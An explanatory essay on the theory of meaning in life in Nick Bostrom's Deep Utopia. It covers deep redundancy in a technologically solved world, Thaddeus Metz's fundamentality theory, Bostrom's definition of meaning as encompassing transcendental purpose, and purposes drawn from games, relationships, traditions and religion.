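# The theory of meaning in life in Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia

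## The solved world and the question of meaning

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is a philosophy book about what people would live for if technology could do everything for them. Bostrom, a philosopher, was the founding director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. His earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with the danger that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. *Deep Utopia* assumes instead that humanity has built such machines safely, governs them well, and has no practical problems left. Bostrom calls this a solved world and asks whether a human life there could still have meaning.

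*Deep Utopia* is awkward to cite because most of it is fiction. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that an older version of Bostrom gives a week of lectures, with one chapter for each day. Students interrupt with questions. The lecturer distributes handouts and assigns readings, many of them allegories, and three friends who have slipped into the audience argue about the lectures afterwards at the public baths. Scott Alexander recounts two of the readings in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. In one, a fox wants to improve the world but is unsure how. In the other, the world's richest man leaves his fortune to his space heater, and the trustees, who have to benefit an object with no preferences, decide to make it intelligent.

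A sentence in *Deep Utopia* may come from the lecturer, a student or an animal, and Bostrom has not committed himself to what any of them says. He told Kirkus Reviews that the fictional lecturer had turned out "a somewhat ridiculous character", and the interviewer remarks that the nested structure let him keep some distance from his own ideas while attacking them from several sides. Alexander notes that Bostrom sometimes gives the devil's advocate's question to a student. Hammerton finds no central thesis and a good deal of hedging, and the last lecture breaks off early. All of this is deliberate. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom said that the book is not structured as a thesis followed by an argument for it. He designed it as "an experience" that people might read before they deliberate about what future they want. His interviews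 are therefore usually better evidence of what he believes than the lectures are. The arguments in the lectures have to be judged on their merits, whoever endorses them.

### From abundance to deep redundancy

The problem begins with technological maturity, which *New Book Summary*, a reader's digest of the book, describes as a state in which control over nature is close to the maximum possible, though some limits remain. A solved world is technologically mature and also well governed. Getting there would mean making AI do what people intend, stopping people from using it for war or oppression, and treating digital minds decently. Bostrom thinks most present effort should go into those tasks, but he sets them aside in the book to ask what comes next.

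People in a solved world would still want things they could not have. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each insist on owning the longest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both. But wanting more would no longer give people a reason to work. If machines do every job better and more cheaply, a person who wants a bigger yacht gains nothing by taking a job, because nobody will pay for the labour.

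Bostrom's forecast concerns the demand for labour, which could collapse however much people wanted to keep earning. The failure of John Maynard Keynes's forecast may seem to count against it, but Keynes was wrong about something else, namely what people would choose to do with their wealth. Almost a century ago the economist predicted that his successors would be four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. People took most of the gain as extra consumption instead, and by Bostrom's rough estimate they now work perhaps a quarter less than they did then.

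At technological maturity, people would enter what Bostrom calls a post-instrumental condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. He builds up to this condition in two stages, the first of which is shallow redundancy, where machines do all or nearly all paid work. A few occupations might survive because customers want a human in the role, however capable the machines are; his examples in Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025) are priests, prostitutes and politicians. Everyone else would have to live without a job. According to Hammerton, Bostrom's remedy, which he supports with historical precedents, is a culture of leisure that would prepare people to enjoy hobbies, the arts, sport, nature and conversation. Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as a "relatively superficial" difficulty, since people without jobs can still get fit, learn Italian or bring up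 their children.

Deep redundancy removes the need for those efforts too. Hammerton reports Bostrom's suggestion that nanobots, or microscopic robots, could condition the body during sleep. Someone who runs every morning for their health would then wake up as fit as if they had already trained. They could still run, but fitness would no longer be a reason to do it. The only reason left would be whatever value running has in itself.

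Learning is a harder case because the shortcut would require changing the brain directly. In conversation with Bi, Bostrom described what this would involve. A machine would first have to read the present state of a person's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, of which there may be trillions, and work out what they encode. It would then have to calculate which changes would add the new skill without damaging existing knowledge or altering the personality too much, and finally make those changes physically. Bostrom considers this a task for mature superintelligence, and he expects reading, thinking and talking to remain the best way to learn until then. The argument requires only that the procedure be possible at technological maturity, however late that arrives. From then on, a student who learns Italian from a grammar book could get the same result much faster through the procedure.

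Bostrom applies the same treatment to one activity after another. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, summarizes his finding that much of what people take to be valuable in itself has a large instrumental component, and loses its appeal once their contribution no longer helps. Parenting is the most uncomfortable example. If an artificial carer were better in every respect, Bostrom writes, a parent who did the job personally might be "slightly harming" the child (quoted in Cuthbertson, *AI and the meaning of life*). Unlike an unnecessary run, the unnecessary effort here would harm someone.

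This reasoning removes some of the reasons for an activity but does not show that none remain. Someone who runs because they love running loses little, while someone who runs only to stay alive for their grandchildren loses nearly the whole point of it. Bostrom's deeper worry is the combined effect of these losses. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he compared practical necessities, such as earning the rent or brushing one's teeth, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts in shape. His working description of purpose was something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's different abilities. Very little would still fit that description if there were a shortcut to nearly every worthwhile result.

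### Supplying the feeling of meaning

Such people need not be bored and miserable, because technological maturity would also give them autopotency, the power to change their own minds and bodies at will, including what they enjoy and what bores them. Bostrom told The Creative Process, an interview series, that human nature itself would become malleable, a more profound change than the end of work. Cuthbertson quotes him on the resulting choice between being "bored out of our minds" and becoming "pleasure blobs", passive minds in artificial contentment.

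Autopotency extends beyond pleasure to the sense of meaning. Alexander points out that people often call a drug trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives. A civilisation that can edit brains could produce that feeling whenever anyone wanted it, so nobody in a solved world would have to feel that life was pointless. The remaining worry is that these people would feel happy and feel that their lives had meaning, but that these feelings would be, in Alexander's words, "objectively wrong".

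Bostrom borrows a case from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which a character called Peer has rewired his brain to exult in carving perfect chair legs, even after hundreds of thousands of them. Peer is never bored, but his life is still boring, and he cannot change that by editing his own mind. Ordinary emotions can misfire in a similar way, as when a person is terrified of a harmless spider or proud of a prize they won by fraud. The feeling is real in each case, but the facts do not justify it. It is easy to say whether a utopian would have a sense of meaning, but whether that sense would be warranted is a separate question without an easy answer.

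A utopian life could lack meaning and still be very good in other respects. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that raw pleasure, though a trite subject, "might ultimately be the most important single thing" in a utopian future.

### What philosophers mean by meaning in life

Whether the feeling would be warranted depends on what meaning is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), in its revision of June 2026, surveys a field that analytic philosophers have built up mostly since the 1980s. They distinguish the meaning *of* life, which concerns whether the human species as a whole has a point, from meaning *in* life, which concerns a single person. Most of them work on the latter, which is also the one that matters for Bostrom's problem. Meaning in life comes in degrees, and most philosophers hold that it is good for its own sake. This matters here because if meaning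 were only a means to something else, a solved world could dispense with it, as it does with exercise.

Meaning differs from happiness. The standard illustration is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine gives its user any experiences they like, but the events they experience aren't really happening. A life inside it could be happy, yet very few philosophers think it could plausibly be meaningful. Autopotency resembles a portable version of the machine, but people who have edited their moods can still live among real friends and look at real paintings. Meaning also differs from moral rightness. Making a scientific discovery or becoming an excellent dancer can add meaning to a life without making anyone more virtuous.

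Effort is also not enough to give a life meaning. The Greek gods condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and philosophers use his life as an example of one that is strenuous but meaningless. The main theories disagree about whether his life would have meaning if he had autopotency and made himself adore the stone.

Subjectivism makes meaning depend on what a person cares about or chooses. Roughly, something is meaningful for people if they set out to get it and succeed. On the simplest version, the contented Sisyphus has a meaningful life, and utopians could quickly gain meaning by using autopotency to change what they want. Critics offer counterexamples, such as people who devote themselves to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on their heads or to long-distance spitting. Some subjectivists accept that these lives have meaning. Others require a special kind of attitude, for example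 a desire that is part of the person's identity, but this is of limited help in excluding them if people can rewrite their identities too.

Objectivism holds that meaning depends at least partly on what is worth caring about, regardless of what anyone wants. Sisyphus's feelings have changed but his task has not, so the objectivist has no reason to think that his life has become more meaningful. An objectivist would ask whether a solved world contains things that merit devotion, and whether people whose help nobody needs can be connected to them in the right way. The theory that Bostrom examines most closely, by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, is objectivist.

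Supernaturalists think that meaning depends on God or a soul. The extreme version holds that life has no meaning without them, while the moderate version holds that it lacks only the greatest kind. Supernaturalism is a claim about what meaning requires, so an atheist can accept it and conclude that life has none. A solved world would leave that dispute mostly unchanged, since engineering can't change whether God exists.

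### A particle accelerator for values

Deep utopia may be thousands of years away, or may never come, but Bostrom argues that it can serve as a "philosophical particle accelerator", in a passage of the first lecture that Kirkus Reviews reproduces. Physicists study what matter is made of by producing conditions far more extreme than any in daily life, and Bostrom hopes that an extreme scenario will expose "the elementary constituents of our values" in the same way. In a press report that the economist Robin Hanson quotes on his blog Overcoming Bias, Bostrom speaks of smashing values into one another to study their composition.

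A nurse's job provides a wage, the exercise of skill, the company of colleagues, the gratitude of patients and the fact that some of those patients would have died otherwise. Because these come together, a nurse who finds the work meaningful may not know which of them makes it so. In a solved world, the nurse could still exercise skill and have the company of colleagues, but the patients would recover without any nurse. Anyone who feels that the job has then lost its meaning has learned that, for them, the meaning lay in being necessary. This thought experiment does not depend on any forecast being correct.

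Bostrom also has a more practical reason. He believes that civilisation is approaching a critical juncture and will soon have to choose what kind of future it wants. Hammerton thinks both reasons are excellent but complains that Bostrom never returns to them, so that many readers may doubt whether the long discussion of deep redundancy was worth it. Hanson does not believe that creatures at a human level of ability would have values much like Bostrom's in any future close to this one, and he notes how little the book says about honour, conquest or having innumerable descendants. This is a serious objection to using the book as a guide to the far future, but a weaker one to the accelerator, which is meant to analyse the values its readers hold now. Readers with different values might still get different results.

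Bostrom raised a different difficulty when he told Clearer Thinking that people's goals and sense of identity depend on their present circumstances, so a radically different life can look like somebody else's. A reader who finds the solved world empty may have discovered something about meaning, or may only be reacting to how unfamiliar that world is. We can't tell which by intuition alone, and that is a good reason to want a theory of what meaning consists in.

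## From Metz's theory to Bostrom's definition of meaning

Bostrom takes his main theory of meaning from Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Johannesburg who spent about ten years on the question. In *Meaning in Life*, Metz (2013) starts with people whose lives are widely thought to have had great meaning: Nelson Mandela, Mother Teresa, Albert Einstein, Charles Darwin, Pablo Picasso and Fyodor Dostoyevsky, or at least the popular image of them. He groups their accomplishments under the old heading of the good, the true and the beautiful, by which he means moral achievement, intellectual enquiry and artistic creation. He hopes to find something that all meaningful lives share, just as rain, the ocean, tap water and tears are all H2O.

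### The fundamentality theory

Simpler accounts of great meaning, based on absorption, attention or creativity, do not fit every case. Metz (2011), in *The good, the true, and the beautiful*, considers the idea that great meaning comes from losing oneself in an activity. But people lose themselves in video games without gaining great meaning, and Mother Teresa's life had great meaning although she was probably not absorbed in changing bedpans. Paying close attention to something real is not enough either, since one can pay close attention to a belly button. Creativity fits Picasso's life but not Mother Teresa's, because her care for the sick was not original.

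Metz calls his own answer the fundamentality theory. It holds that people's lives have more meaning the more they use their reason and direct it positively at the "fundamental conditions of human existence" (quoted in Yamaguchi, 2015, *Agreement and Sympathy*).

A condition is fundamental if it is responsible for many others. People's ability to make their own decisions shapes most of what happens in their lives, so Mandela supported something fundamental when he helped to free people from tyranny, while someone who trims people's toenails does not. Darwin's discovery of evolution gave his life more meaning than a theory of which personal ads attract the most replies would have, because evolution explains a great deal about human beings. Great novels deal with love, war or death, which shape much of the rest of human experience. A novel about breathing would not deal with something fundamental,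 because breathing is necessary for human life but doesn't explain much about it.

Metz uses "reason" broadly, to cover every kind of intelligence that people have and other animals lack, including emotions that respond to judgement (Matheson 2015, *Fundamentality and Extradimensional Final Value*). The orientation has to be positive, as when someone produces, protects, reveals or respects a fundamental condition. It also has to be substantial, which rules out an heir who helps people by posting a cheque to a charity but puts almost nothing of himself into it, and an amateur who has memorised E=mc² without understanding what makes it fundamental.

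In the 2011 paper, Metz also suggests a stricter version, which requires some advance on the past. Moral effort would have to succeed in changing people's lives. A thinker would have to discover a new theory, not just master an existing one, and an artist would have to break with tradition. Metz does not insist on this version, but it makes a large difference to utopians.

The overall shape of a life can also add meaning. In *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (Morioka, 2015), which collects essays by thirteen critics of Metz with his replies, Hasko von Kriegstein lists the patterns Metz has in mind. One is variety. The hero of the film *Groundhog Day* relives a single day until he has filled it with worthwhile deeds, but his life would have more meaning if he could move on to different things. A life that gets better has more meaning than one that gets worse. People can also add meaning to their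 lives by learning from their mistakes and using the lessons, by having influence after death, or by living a life that makes a compelling and original story.

Another critic in the volume, Mark Wells, raises an objection that is directly relevant to the solved world. It concerns consequentialism about meaning, the view that a life is meaningful to the extent that it brings about good results. Metz rejects this view, partly because of a thought experiment, borrowed from Robert Nozick, about a machine that can produce any result at the push of a button. He judges that people who work hard for a good result have more meaningful lives than people who press the button for it, although the result is the same. Wells replies that consequentialists can agree with this judgment if they say that a good result is better when someone has worked hard for it. They could answer almost any other counterexample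 in the same way, so thought experiments alone cannot refute them.

Metz answers that consequentialists who accept all his judgements about which lives have more meaning have conceded the practical question of how to live. That is fair, but it doesn't settle why those lives have more meaning. Mandela's life might have been meaningful because of what he did or because of what came of it. Landau, another critic, suspects that Metz's examples rely on results more than Metz would like. The difference seldom matters in ordinary life, where good actions and good results usually go together, but it matters in a solved world, where the good results arrive whatever anybody does.

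### Loving the good without producing it

In the argument Hammerton reports, Bostrom reads Metz's theory as requiring people with meaningful lives to add something of value to the world as well as care about the good. On this reading, utopians whose efforts are redundant lack a crucial ingredient of meaning because they add nothing. But they could still be virtuous people who love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities to do so than we have, and Bostrom asks why this isn't enough.

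Bostrom reads Metz more strictly than necessary. In his summary for Morioka's volume, Metz writes that people can engage with the fundamental conditions of life by learning what they are, protecting them, or expressing "respect for or appreciation of" them, so appreciation already counts. A utopian who spends thirty years coming to understand physics, long after machines have finished it, substantially orients her reason towards something fundamental. Only the stricter reading would exclude her, because it demands new discoveries.

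The patterns in a whole life are not much of an obstacle either. Utopians could have plenty of variety, and their lives could keep improving for a very long time. But they would have fewer misfortunes to learn from and less chance of influencing those who come after them.

Moreover, people whose help is unnecessary can still produce something. A nurse who dresses a wound has dressed it even if a machine was standing by to do the same, though she lacks the knowledge that the patient needed her. Metz's judgement about the button seems to imply that her work adds meaning, since he thinks hard work does so even when an effortless alternative exists. But in his example nothing happens unless somebody acts, whereas the nurse's patient would have recovered anyway. And if the machine would have done a better job, as in Bostrom's example of the artificial carer, she hardly supports the patient by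 insisting on doing it herself.

Metz's defenders have the most to say about Bostrom's closing question, which Metz came close to answering in advance. In the 2011 paper he considers people who wish that others be helped and are pleased to see it happen, and he denies that this is enough for great meaning: "one must of course do a lot of helping". Yamaguchi quotes the reverse case from the 2013 book, in which a Mother Teresa helps as many people as the real one but does it from fear of damnation, and loves neither them nor the work. Metz thinks her life would still have some meaning. The two cases suggest that he gives more weight to what people do than to what they love. He also understands meaning partly as whatever merits pride or admiration, and people who love a symphony cannot take much pride in it if somebody else wrote it.

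There is a good reply to this on Bostrom's behalf. We think poorly of people who wish others well but do nothing more, because in our world others need help. If a man wishes that the hungry had food, and is delighted when someone else feeds them, but never helps feed them himself, we doubt that he cares very much. In a solved world nobody is hungry, so his inactivity would not be evidence against his love.

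This reply removes a suspicion about utopians' character, but it does not show that they achieve anything, as all of Metz's exemplars did. On Metz's terms, Bostrom's argument shows that utopian lives could have some meaning, and perhaps a good deal of it where the appreciation is as demanding as thirty years of physics. It does not show that they could have the kind of meaning Mandela's life had, since that depended on an injustice that a solved world would not contain. The 2011 paper covers only great meaning, and Metz left extending the theory to ordinary lives for later work. He called *Deep Utopia* "brilliant" in an endorsement on the book's website, but this does not establish whether he accepts the argument.

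### Meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose

Anyone who thinks that appreciation is enough needs a theory of meaning that allows it to be. Bostrom offers one under the name "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". A reader copied the definition into a review on Goodreads, and the wording here follows that quotation. According to Bostrom, a purpose P is the meaning of a person S's life if and only if it meets three conditions:

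1. P is encompassing for S.
2. S has a strong reason to embrace P.
3. That reason comes from a "context of justification that is external to S's mundane existence".

At least one reviewer has mistakenly credited this definition to Metz. His formula does not mention purposes or require reasons from outside everyday life. He also argues at length against what he calls purpose theory, the view that a life gets its meaning from fulfilling a purpose that God has assigned. Hammerton is right to present the definition as Bostrom's own, made of familiar elements "put together in a somewhat original way".

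In Morioka's volume, Metz says that philosophers who talk about meaning in life have several related ideas in mind: purpose, transcendence, what merits admiration, and the story that a life makes. Bostrom's definition uses the first two and leaves out the others. This makes meaning easier for utopians to attain, because they would find it hard to earn admiration when nobody needs their help.

The definition is terse, and the everyday examples that follow are not Bostrom's. A purpose is encompassing if it can take up a large part of a person's time and energy. Renovating a kitchen is too small, while bringing up a family or campaigning against a disease may be large enough. The words "for S" make the standard relative to the person, since what fills one person's life may be another's hobby. This sets a high bar for utopians, because someone with an enhanced mind and a lifespan of many thousands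 of years might finish in an afternoon what would occupy one of us for decades.

The demand for a strong reason excludes devotion to things that don't deserve it. The man who keeps exactly 3,732 hairs on his head may have a purpose that fills his life, but he has no good reason to embrace it. As Bostrom words the definition, people only need to *have* such a reason. They need not act on it, succeed if they do, or even know about it, so someone could live and die without discovering the meaning of their own life. For Metz, by contrast, meaning depends on how people actually use their capacity for reason.

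The most unusual part of Bostrom's definition is the demand for an external reason. Most of people's strong reasons come from inside their daily lives. A woman works to pay the rent, and she rents her flat because it is close to her work. Each activity gives her a reason for the other, but neither gives her a reason to keep doing both. Similarly, the rules of chess give players a strong reason to protect the king but no reason to play chess. Bostrom's condition requires a reason that justifies a life's purpose from outside the ordinary business of that life, and the purpose is transcendental in this sense. A command from God would be an obvious candidate, but the wording does not require the source to be supernatural.

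Metz holds that the things worth a person's devotion are the fundamental conditions of human existence. Bostrom's definition does not specify what is worth devotion, so it needs a separate account of what people have strong reason to do. Metz's theory also measures how much meaning a life has, while Bostrom's states when a purpose qualifies as the meaning of a life. Most importantly for utopia, Bostrom drops any requirement to produce value. Hammerton stresses that on this theory a life can get its meaning from virtuously loving and appreciating the good.

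To fit the definition, appreciation would have to be a purpose as well as an attitude. A utopian might, for example, set out to understand and love as much of what is good as she can. That project could fill even a very long life. The worth of these things, which does not depend on her habits or tastes, would give her a strong reason to take it up. So under the definition appreciation can be enough for meaning, as Bostrom hinted when he asked why it wouldn't be. This will not persuade people who believe that a meaningful life has to accomplish something, since they will say that the definition leaves out the most important requirement.

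### Peer and the chair legs

Peer, who contentedly carves chair legs in *Permutation City*, is a useful test because he already has everything that editing his own mind can give him. Bostrom judges Peer's life to be boring, but a boring life might still have meaning if it served some important purpose. The verdicts below on whether Peer meets the three conditions go beyond Bostrom's judgement and should not be attributed to him.

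Carving is probably an encompassing purpose for Peer, given how many chair legs he has made and how much he wants to make the next one. It might not qualify if an encompassing purpose also had to draw on many different abilities, but the quoted definition does not require this.

It is less clear whether he has a strong reason to embrace carving. He enjoys it enormously, and enjoyment is a reason to do something. But if he had wired himself to love making lampshades, he would have had the same reason to make lampshades. Subjectivists may accept his enjoyment as reason enough. Objectivists will reply that nothing about carving chair legs merits a lifetime of devotion.

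Even if the subjectivists are right about that, Peer does not meet the requirement of an external reason. Any reason he has to carve comes from a preference that he installed in himself, and that preference is part of the life that the purpose is supposed to justify. If he increased his enjoyment a thousandfold, he would have a much stronger reason to carve, but the reason would still come from within that life. Autopotency alone therefore cannot satisfy the requirement.

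Carving chair legs is therefore not the meaning of Peer's life, but his life may still have one. The definition only requires people to have a reason to adopt a purpose, so some other purpose might meet all three conditions even if Peer ignores it and goes on carving.

Metz would also deny that making chair legs gives Peer's life meaning, though on different grounds. One of his examples of a happy but meaningless life is that of a Sisyphus whom the gods have made content by altering his brain. Peer altered his own brain, but this makes little difference on Metz's theory, since chair legs explain almost nothing else about human existence. The endless repetition would also count against the meaning of Peer's life as a whole.

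Bostrom's definition is ambiguous about what counts as a person's "mundane existence". Suppose that Peer carves exactly as before, with the same delight, but people now need his chairs because they have nothing to sit on. He has gained a reason to carve that does not depend on his tastes. If his "mundane existence" means his own wants and routines, this reason is external to it, and he may well meet all three conditions. If it means ordinary worldly life in general, then supplying furniture is part of it, and he still fails. The quoted wording refers to S's mundane existence in particular, which favours the narrower reading without settling the matter. On that reading, other people could give utopians purposes that count as the meaning of their lives, while on the wider one utopians would need a source of reasons beyond human affairs.

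## Self-chosen purposes, purposes given by others, and religion

Bostrom's definition of meaning requires the reason for embracing a purpose to be external, but it places no condition on who sets the purpose. A doctor who decides to spend her career fighting malaria sets her own purpose, but her reason is that children would otherwise die, and she would have that reason even if she had chosen to ignore it. A recruit whose sergeant orders him to dig a hole and fill it in again gets his purpose from somebody else, yet he has little reason to care about the hole. People often suppose that a real purpose has to come from outside, but this confuses who sets the purpose with where the reason to embrace it comes from. Utopians may therefore choose their own purposes, as long as they don't also have to invent the reasons for embracing them.

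Bostrom also arranges views of meaning in steps, from the most subjective to the most objective. James, a reader who posted detailed notes on Goodreads, objects that this "isn't actually a spectrum". He sees an abrupt change at the second-to-last step, where an abstraction such as "my best interest" or "best for the world" becomes a thing in its own right. What a woman wants now and what she would want if she knew more are both facts about her mind. If there is also a fact about what is best for the world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, she can't reach it by gradually refining her wants. James seems right, though the order may still help show how much a utopian could achieve by editing her own mind.

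External reasons can fall on either side of James's switch. A friend's wish is external to a person's own wants, but it is only a fact about somebody's mind. Several of Bostrom's candidate purposes rely on such reasons and will satisfy some people but not others. Alexander sorts the candidates by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating.

### Games and mountains

Some people only want something to strive for, and an artificial purpose is enough for them. Bostrom gives the example of golf in his Clearer Thinking interview. Players adopt the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes, and part of the goal is to use only a club, which is inconvenient. Technology can't achieve this goal for them, because using a machine to drop the ball into every hole wouldn't count as playing golf. Climbing Everest works in the same way. Alexander points out that people can already hire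 a helicopter to the summit, and everyone knows that this doesn't count. Being carried up by nanobots wouldn't count either.

Only the climber's own decision commits her to this purpose, so she would let nobody down by giving up halfway. Bostrom admits that such goals are "fake purposes in some sense". Under his definition, the difficulty is that her reason to reach the summit comes from a wish she adopted to have something to do. An objectivist might argue that she has a better reason, because overcoming difficulty is valuable whatever anyone wants. That would justify taking up some hard challenge, but it would not give her a reason to choose Everest over chess. A life spent on difficult achievements in general might therefore have a better claim to meaning than a life spent on any one of them.

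Alexander doubts that sport would stay exciting. Success in weightlifting depends on biology and training. If scientists fully understood both, a computer could tell each lifter exactly how much they could lift in two years. The few people with the best genes would then compete to follow the perfect regimen, and one of them would lose because he missed a session to attend his mother's funeral. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor would buy the best one, and contests would turn into arguments over which advantages were fair. Team games would keep some uncertainty, since even a perfect forecaster might give one side only a 78.6% chance of winning.

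These points undermine competition more than climbing. A woman who knows from a forecast that she will reach the top in nine days still has to climb for nine days, with the same effort and the same view. But she may miss the suspense, which for some people is the reason to climb.

Others will say that a climb doesn't count unless the climber might die. The book briefly suggests zones where utopia is suspended and machines don't rescue anyone. Alexander likes this idea better than almost anything else in the book, but asks what should happen when someone lying in a crevasse changes their mind, and whether the law should allow a zone without a safe word. Besides restoring excitement, such zones could make people's help matter again. If a climber falls where machines can't help, her partner may be the only one who can save her. A strict critic will still object that the two of them sought out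 the emergency.

### Purposes from other people

A stricter person wants to make a difference to somebody else. In Alexander's version of Bostrom's answer, person A pledges to be sad unless person B climbs Everest. If A is too cheerful to keep the pledge, A can use neurotechnology to guarantee the sadness. B cares about A, so B has to climb. A machine can't go instead, because the pledge concerns B. A also benefits, having helped a fellow utopian by giving them a purpose. Davis calls this the "gift of purpose". James gives a more violent example, in which a friend arranges to fall into a pool of lava unless someone proves a theorem by a deadline without help from AI.

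Alexander finds the scheme gimmicky, and Bostrom conceded on the Clearer Thinking podcast that the bare two-person case was "a bit hokey perhaps". But the scheme has one advantage over the solitary climb, because B's reason is A's happiness, which does not depend on B's tastes. That reason is external if "mundane existence" means B's own wants and routines.

But A created the unhappiness only so that B could remove it, and A could much more easily edit it away. If B can persuade A to do that, B doesn't need to make the climb. If A has made the pledge irrevocable, B has good grounds for resentment, because A has in effect taken a hostage. One climb is also far too small to be an encompassing purpose. To give B a purpose that filled a life, A would have to keep making threats for decades.

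Bostrom calls his more serious proposal sociocultural entanglement. People already want things from one another that only a particular person can supply. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed him for Clearer Thinking, gave the example of a bride who asks her brother to speak at her wedding. She wants to hear what he thinks, so she may be disappointed if he reads out something an AI wrote, however good it is. A scarf knitted by a friend differs in the same way from an identical one made by a machine. James says such relationships have built-in rules, many of which concern who has to do a given task.

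The bride wants to hear from her brother because she cares about him. She did not adopt this wish in order to keep him busy, as A did with the pledge. With autopotency she could remove the wish, but probably only by caring about him less.

Bostrom told Bi that relationships are among the more plausible sources of purpose that could survive. If a robot replaced a parent, did everything better and looked so similar that nobody noticed, the child would get better care but lose the existing relationship with that parent. Bostrom suggests that anyone who values truth in relationships might already count this as a loss. This complicates his claim that parents who care for their children themselves may slightly harm them, because a child can have an interest in who provides the care as well as in how good it is.

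Entanglement is also more likely than the pledge to supply an encompassing purpose. In a line quoted on steve.blog (2024), Bostrom says that everybody has aims and many people have goals, but "relatively few have missions". Giving a wedding speech is only a goal, but a marriage, a family or a lifelong friendship can generate such goals for as long as it lasts. *Deep Utopia* claims only that "cultural and interpersonal complications" might give utopians purposes beyond the challenges they set themselves.

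These purposes depend on people continuing to want one another. If the bride came to prefer a machine's speech, her brother would lose his reason to write one. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom considers artificial companions, some of which might be conscious, that are better at friendship than most humans, just as some humans are already better at it than others. He understands the revulsion many people feel at the idea, but wonders whether a generation that grew up with such companions would regard it as a hang-up.

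Alexander adds politics as a possible source of purpose, and notes that the book barely discusses it. For example, a solved world would still have to decide whether to permit deadly climbing zones. Machines could predict the effects of each option and might even work out what most people would prefer. But citizens who want to govern themselves would still want to make the decision, just as golfers want to hit the ball themselves, and unlike a golf shot, the decision affects everyone.

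### Ancestors and traditions

Alexander imagines a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. Now that she is dead, she cannot change her mind and decide that she prefers a machine. A robot could recite her name every morning for a million years without fulfilling her wish, because only her descendants can do the remembering. Bostrom makes the same point about traditions. Some traditions require the members of a community to take part themselves, so a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not keep such a tradition going.

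Earlier generations set these purposes, and loyalty or gratitude to those generations binds the living to pursue them. The grandmother's wish wasn't contrived to keep her grandchildren occupied, so the complaint about gimmicks doesn't apply to it. But philosophers disagree about whether the wishes of the dead give the living any reasons to act. Remembering a grandmother would also take up very little of a life lasting thousands of years. Keeping up a whole tradition, with its language, music and crafts, could take up much more. An old tradition may not deserve to continue, though, so its members would need a reason beyond its age to devote their lives to it.

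Bostrom answers that such reasons are stronger than they look to us. He told Clearer Thinking that he believes in "quiet values", which include honouring one's ancestors, upholding traditions and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are still there in the daytime but hidden by the sun. In our world, the sun is the urgent need to prevent pain and fight injustice. Once that work is finished, he thinks, people should learn to notice the quiet values and give them more weight. Many of these values are aesthetic, and the significance of an artwork often depends on who made it and why, so if lives became more like artworks, people would often have to do things for themselves.

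James sees the attraction of this but suspects that wasted motion would still be wasted. He would accept people becoming more alert to things they already find valuable, but not a lower standard for what is worth doing. Bostrom can reply that he isn't lowering the standard, because he thinks the reasons already exist but more urgent ones outweigh them. That is a fair answer, but it leaves a problem for his definition, which requires a *strong* reason. When nothing else needs doing, a weak reason may settle how to spend the afternoon, but it is still weak. Either the quiet values are weightier than most people now believe, or "strong" means only stronger than the alternatives.

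A utopian who wants to be practically useful on a grand scale would have to become as capable as the machines. In a passage that steve.blog quotes, Bostrom allows for this but warns that anyone who wanted a chance of being the best at some task would have to start the transformation early and proceed "at close to maximal speed". James worries that the transformation might require giving up something as important as consciousness. If the best problem-solvers are not conscious, he argues, then conscious beings can have only artificial purposes. His conclusion is too strong if entanglement gives conscious beings natural purposes, but it may be true of tasks where it doesn't matter who performs them.

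### God, simulators and enchantment

Machines can't take over religious duties either. Alexander observes that a robot can't go to church for someone at Easter, fast for them on Yom Kippur or live a decent life in their place. For a believer, God sets these purposes, and they are binding because God asks each person individually to fulfil them.

Religious believers also have long experience of being redundant, since an omnipotent God could feed the hungry far better than any soup kitchen. Yet people who volunteer at soup kitchens for religious reasons don't usually decide that their efforts are pointless, because they think God left the work for them to do.

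Divine purposes fit Bostrom's definition well. They can take up an entire life, and a reason that comes from God lies outside worldly affairs, so it is external even on the widest reading of "mundane existence". Their weakness is that they require God to exist. If there is no God, tradition may still give a believer reasons to fast on Yom Kippur, but the believer was wrong about the main reason for fasting.

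Some philosophers think that an assigned purpose would degrade us even if God existed. Kurt Baier argued in 1957 that asking what a human being is *for* is insulting, because it treats the person as a tool. Defenders of God-given purpose answer that God could ask people instead of ordering them and leave them free to refuse. Using people is degrading when it serves ends they have no reason to share, but God's purpose might be good for the people who carry it out, as when a music teacher gives a gifted pupil a difficult piece.

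Bostrom's definition excludes the degrading cases because it requires people to have a strong reason to embrace the purpose. If God had created us so that our quarrels would entertain him, quarrelling would be our function, but we would have no reason to devote our lives to it. If a project deserves a lifetime of effort anyway, people already have a reason to take it up, so it is unclear what God's assignment adds. A believer can answer that a request from someone they love gives them a further reason, as the bride's request does for her brother.

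If we live in a computer simulation, its creators might also have made us for a purpose. Bostrom is well known for arguing that we may live in one, and he jokes about it in *Deep Utopia*. Asking someone for the meaning of life, he writes, is like asking them to recommend a shoe size, especially on "the radical possibility that we are not in a simulation". The right shoe size differs from person to person, but people discover theirs rather than choose it. One way to read the joke is that a simulation could be an exception, because its creators might have had a single purpose for everybody. Even so, learning that they only wanted to study traffic would tell us why we exist without giving us a reason to care about traffic.

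Bostrom gives religion and spirituality a larger role than one might expect in a book about technology. His page for the book calls the challenge of a solved world "not technological but philosophical and spiritual". Hammerton reports that the culture of leisure Bostrom recommends would promote spirituality and the arts. According to the description of his EconTalk interview, *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work*, art and religion might survive the end of work or "even become more necessary".

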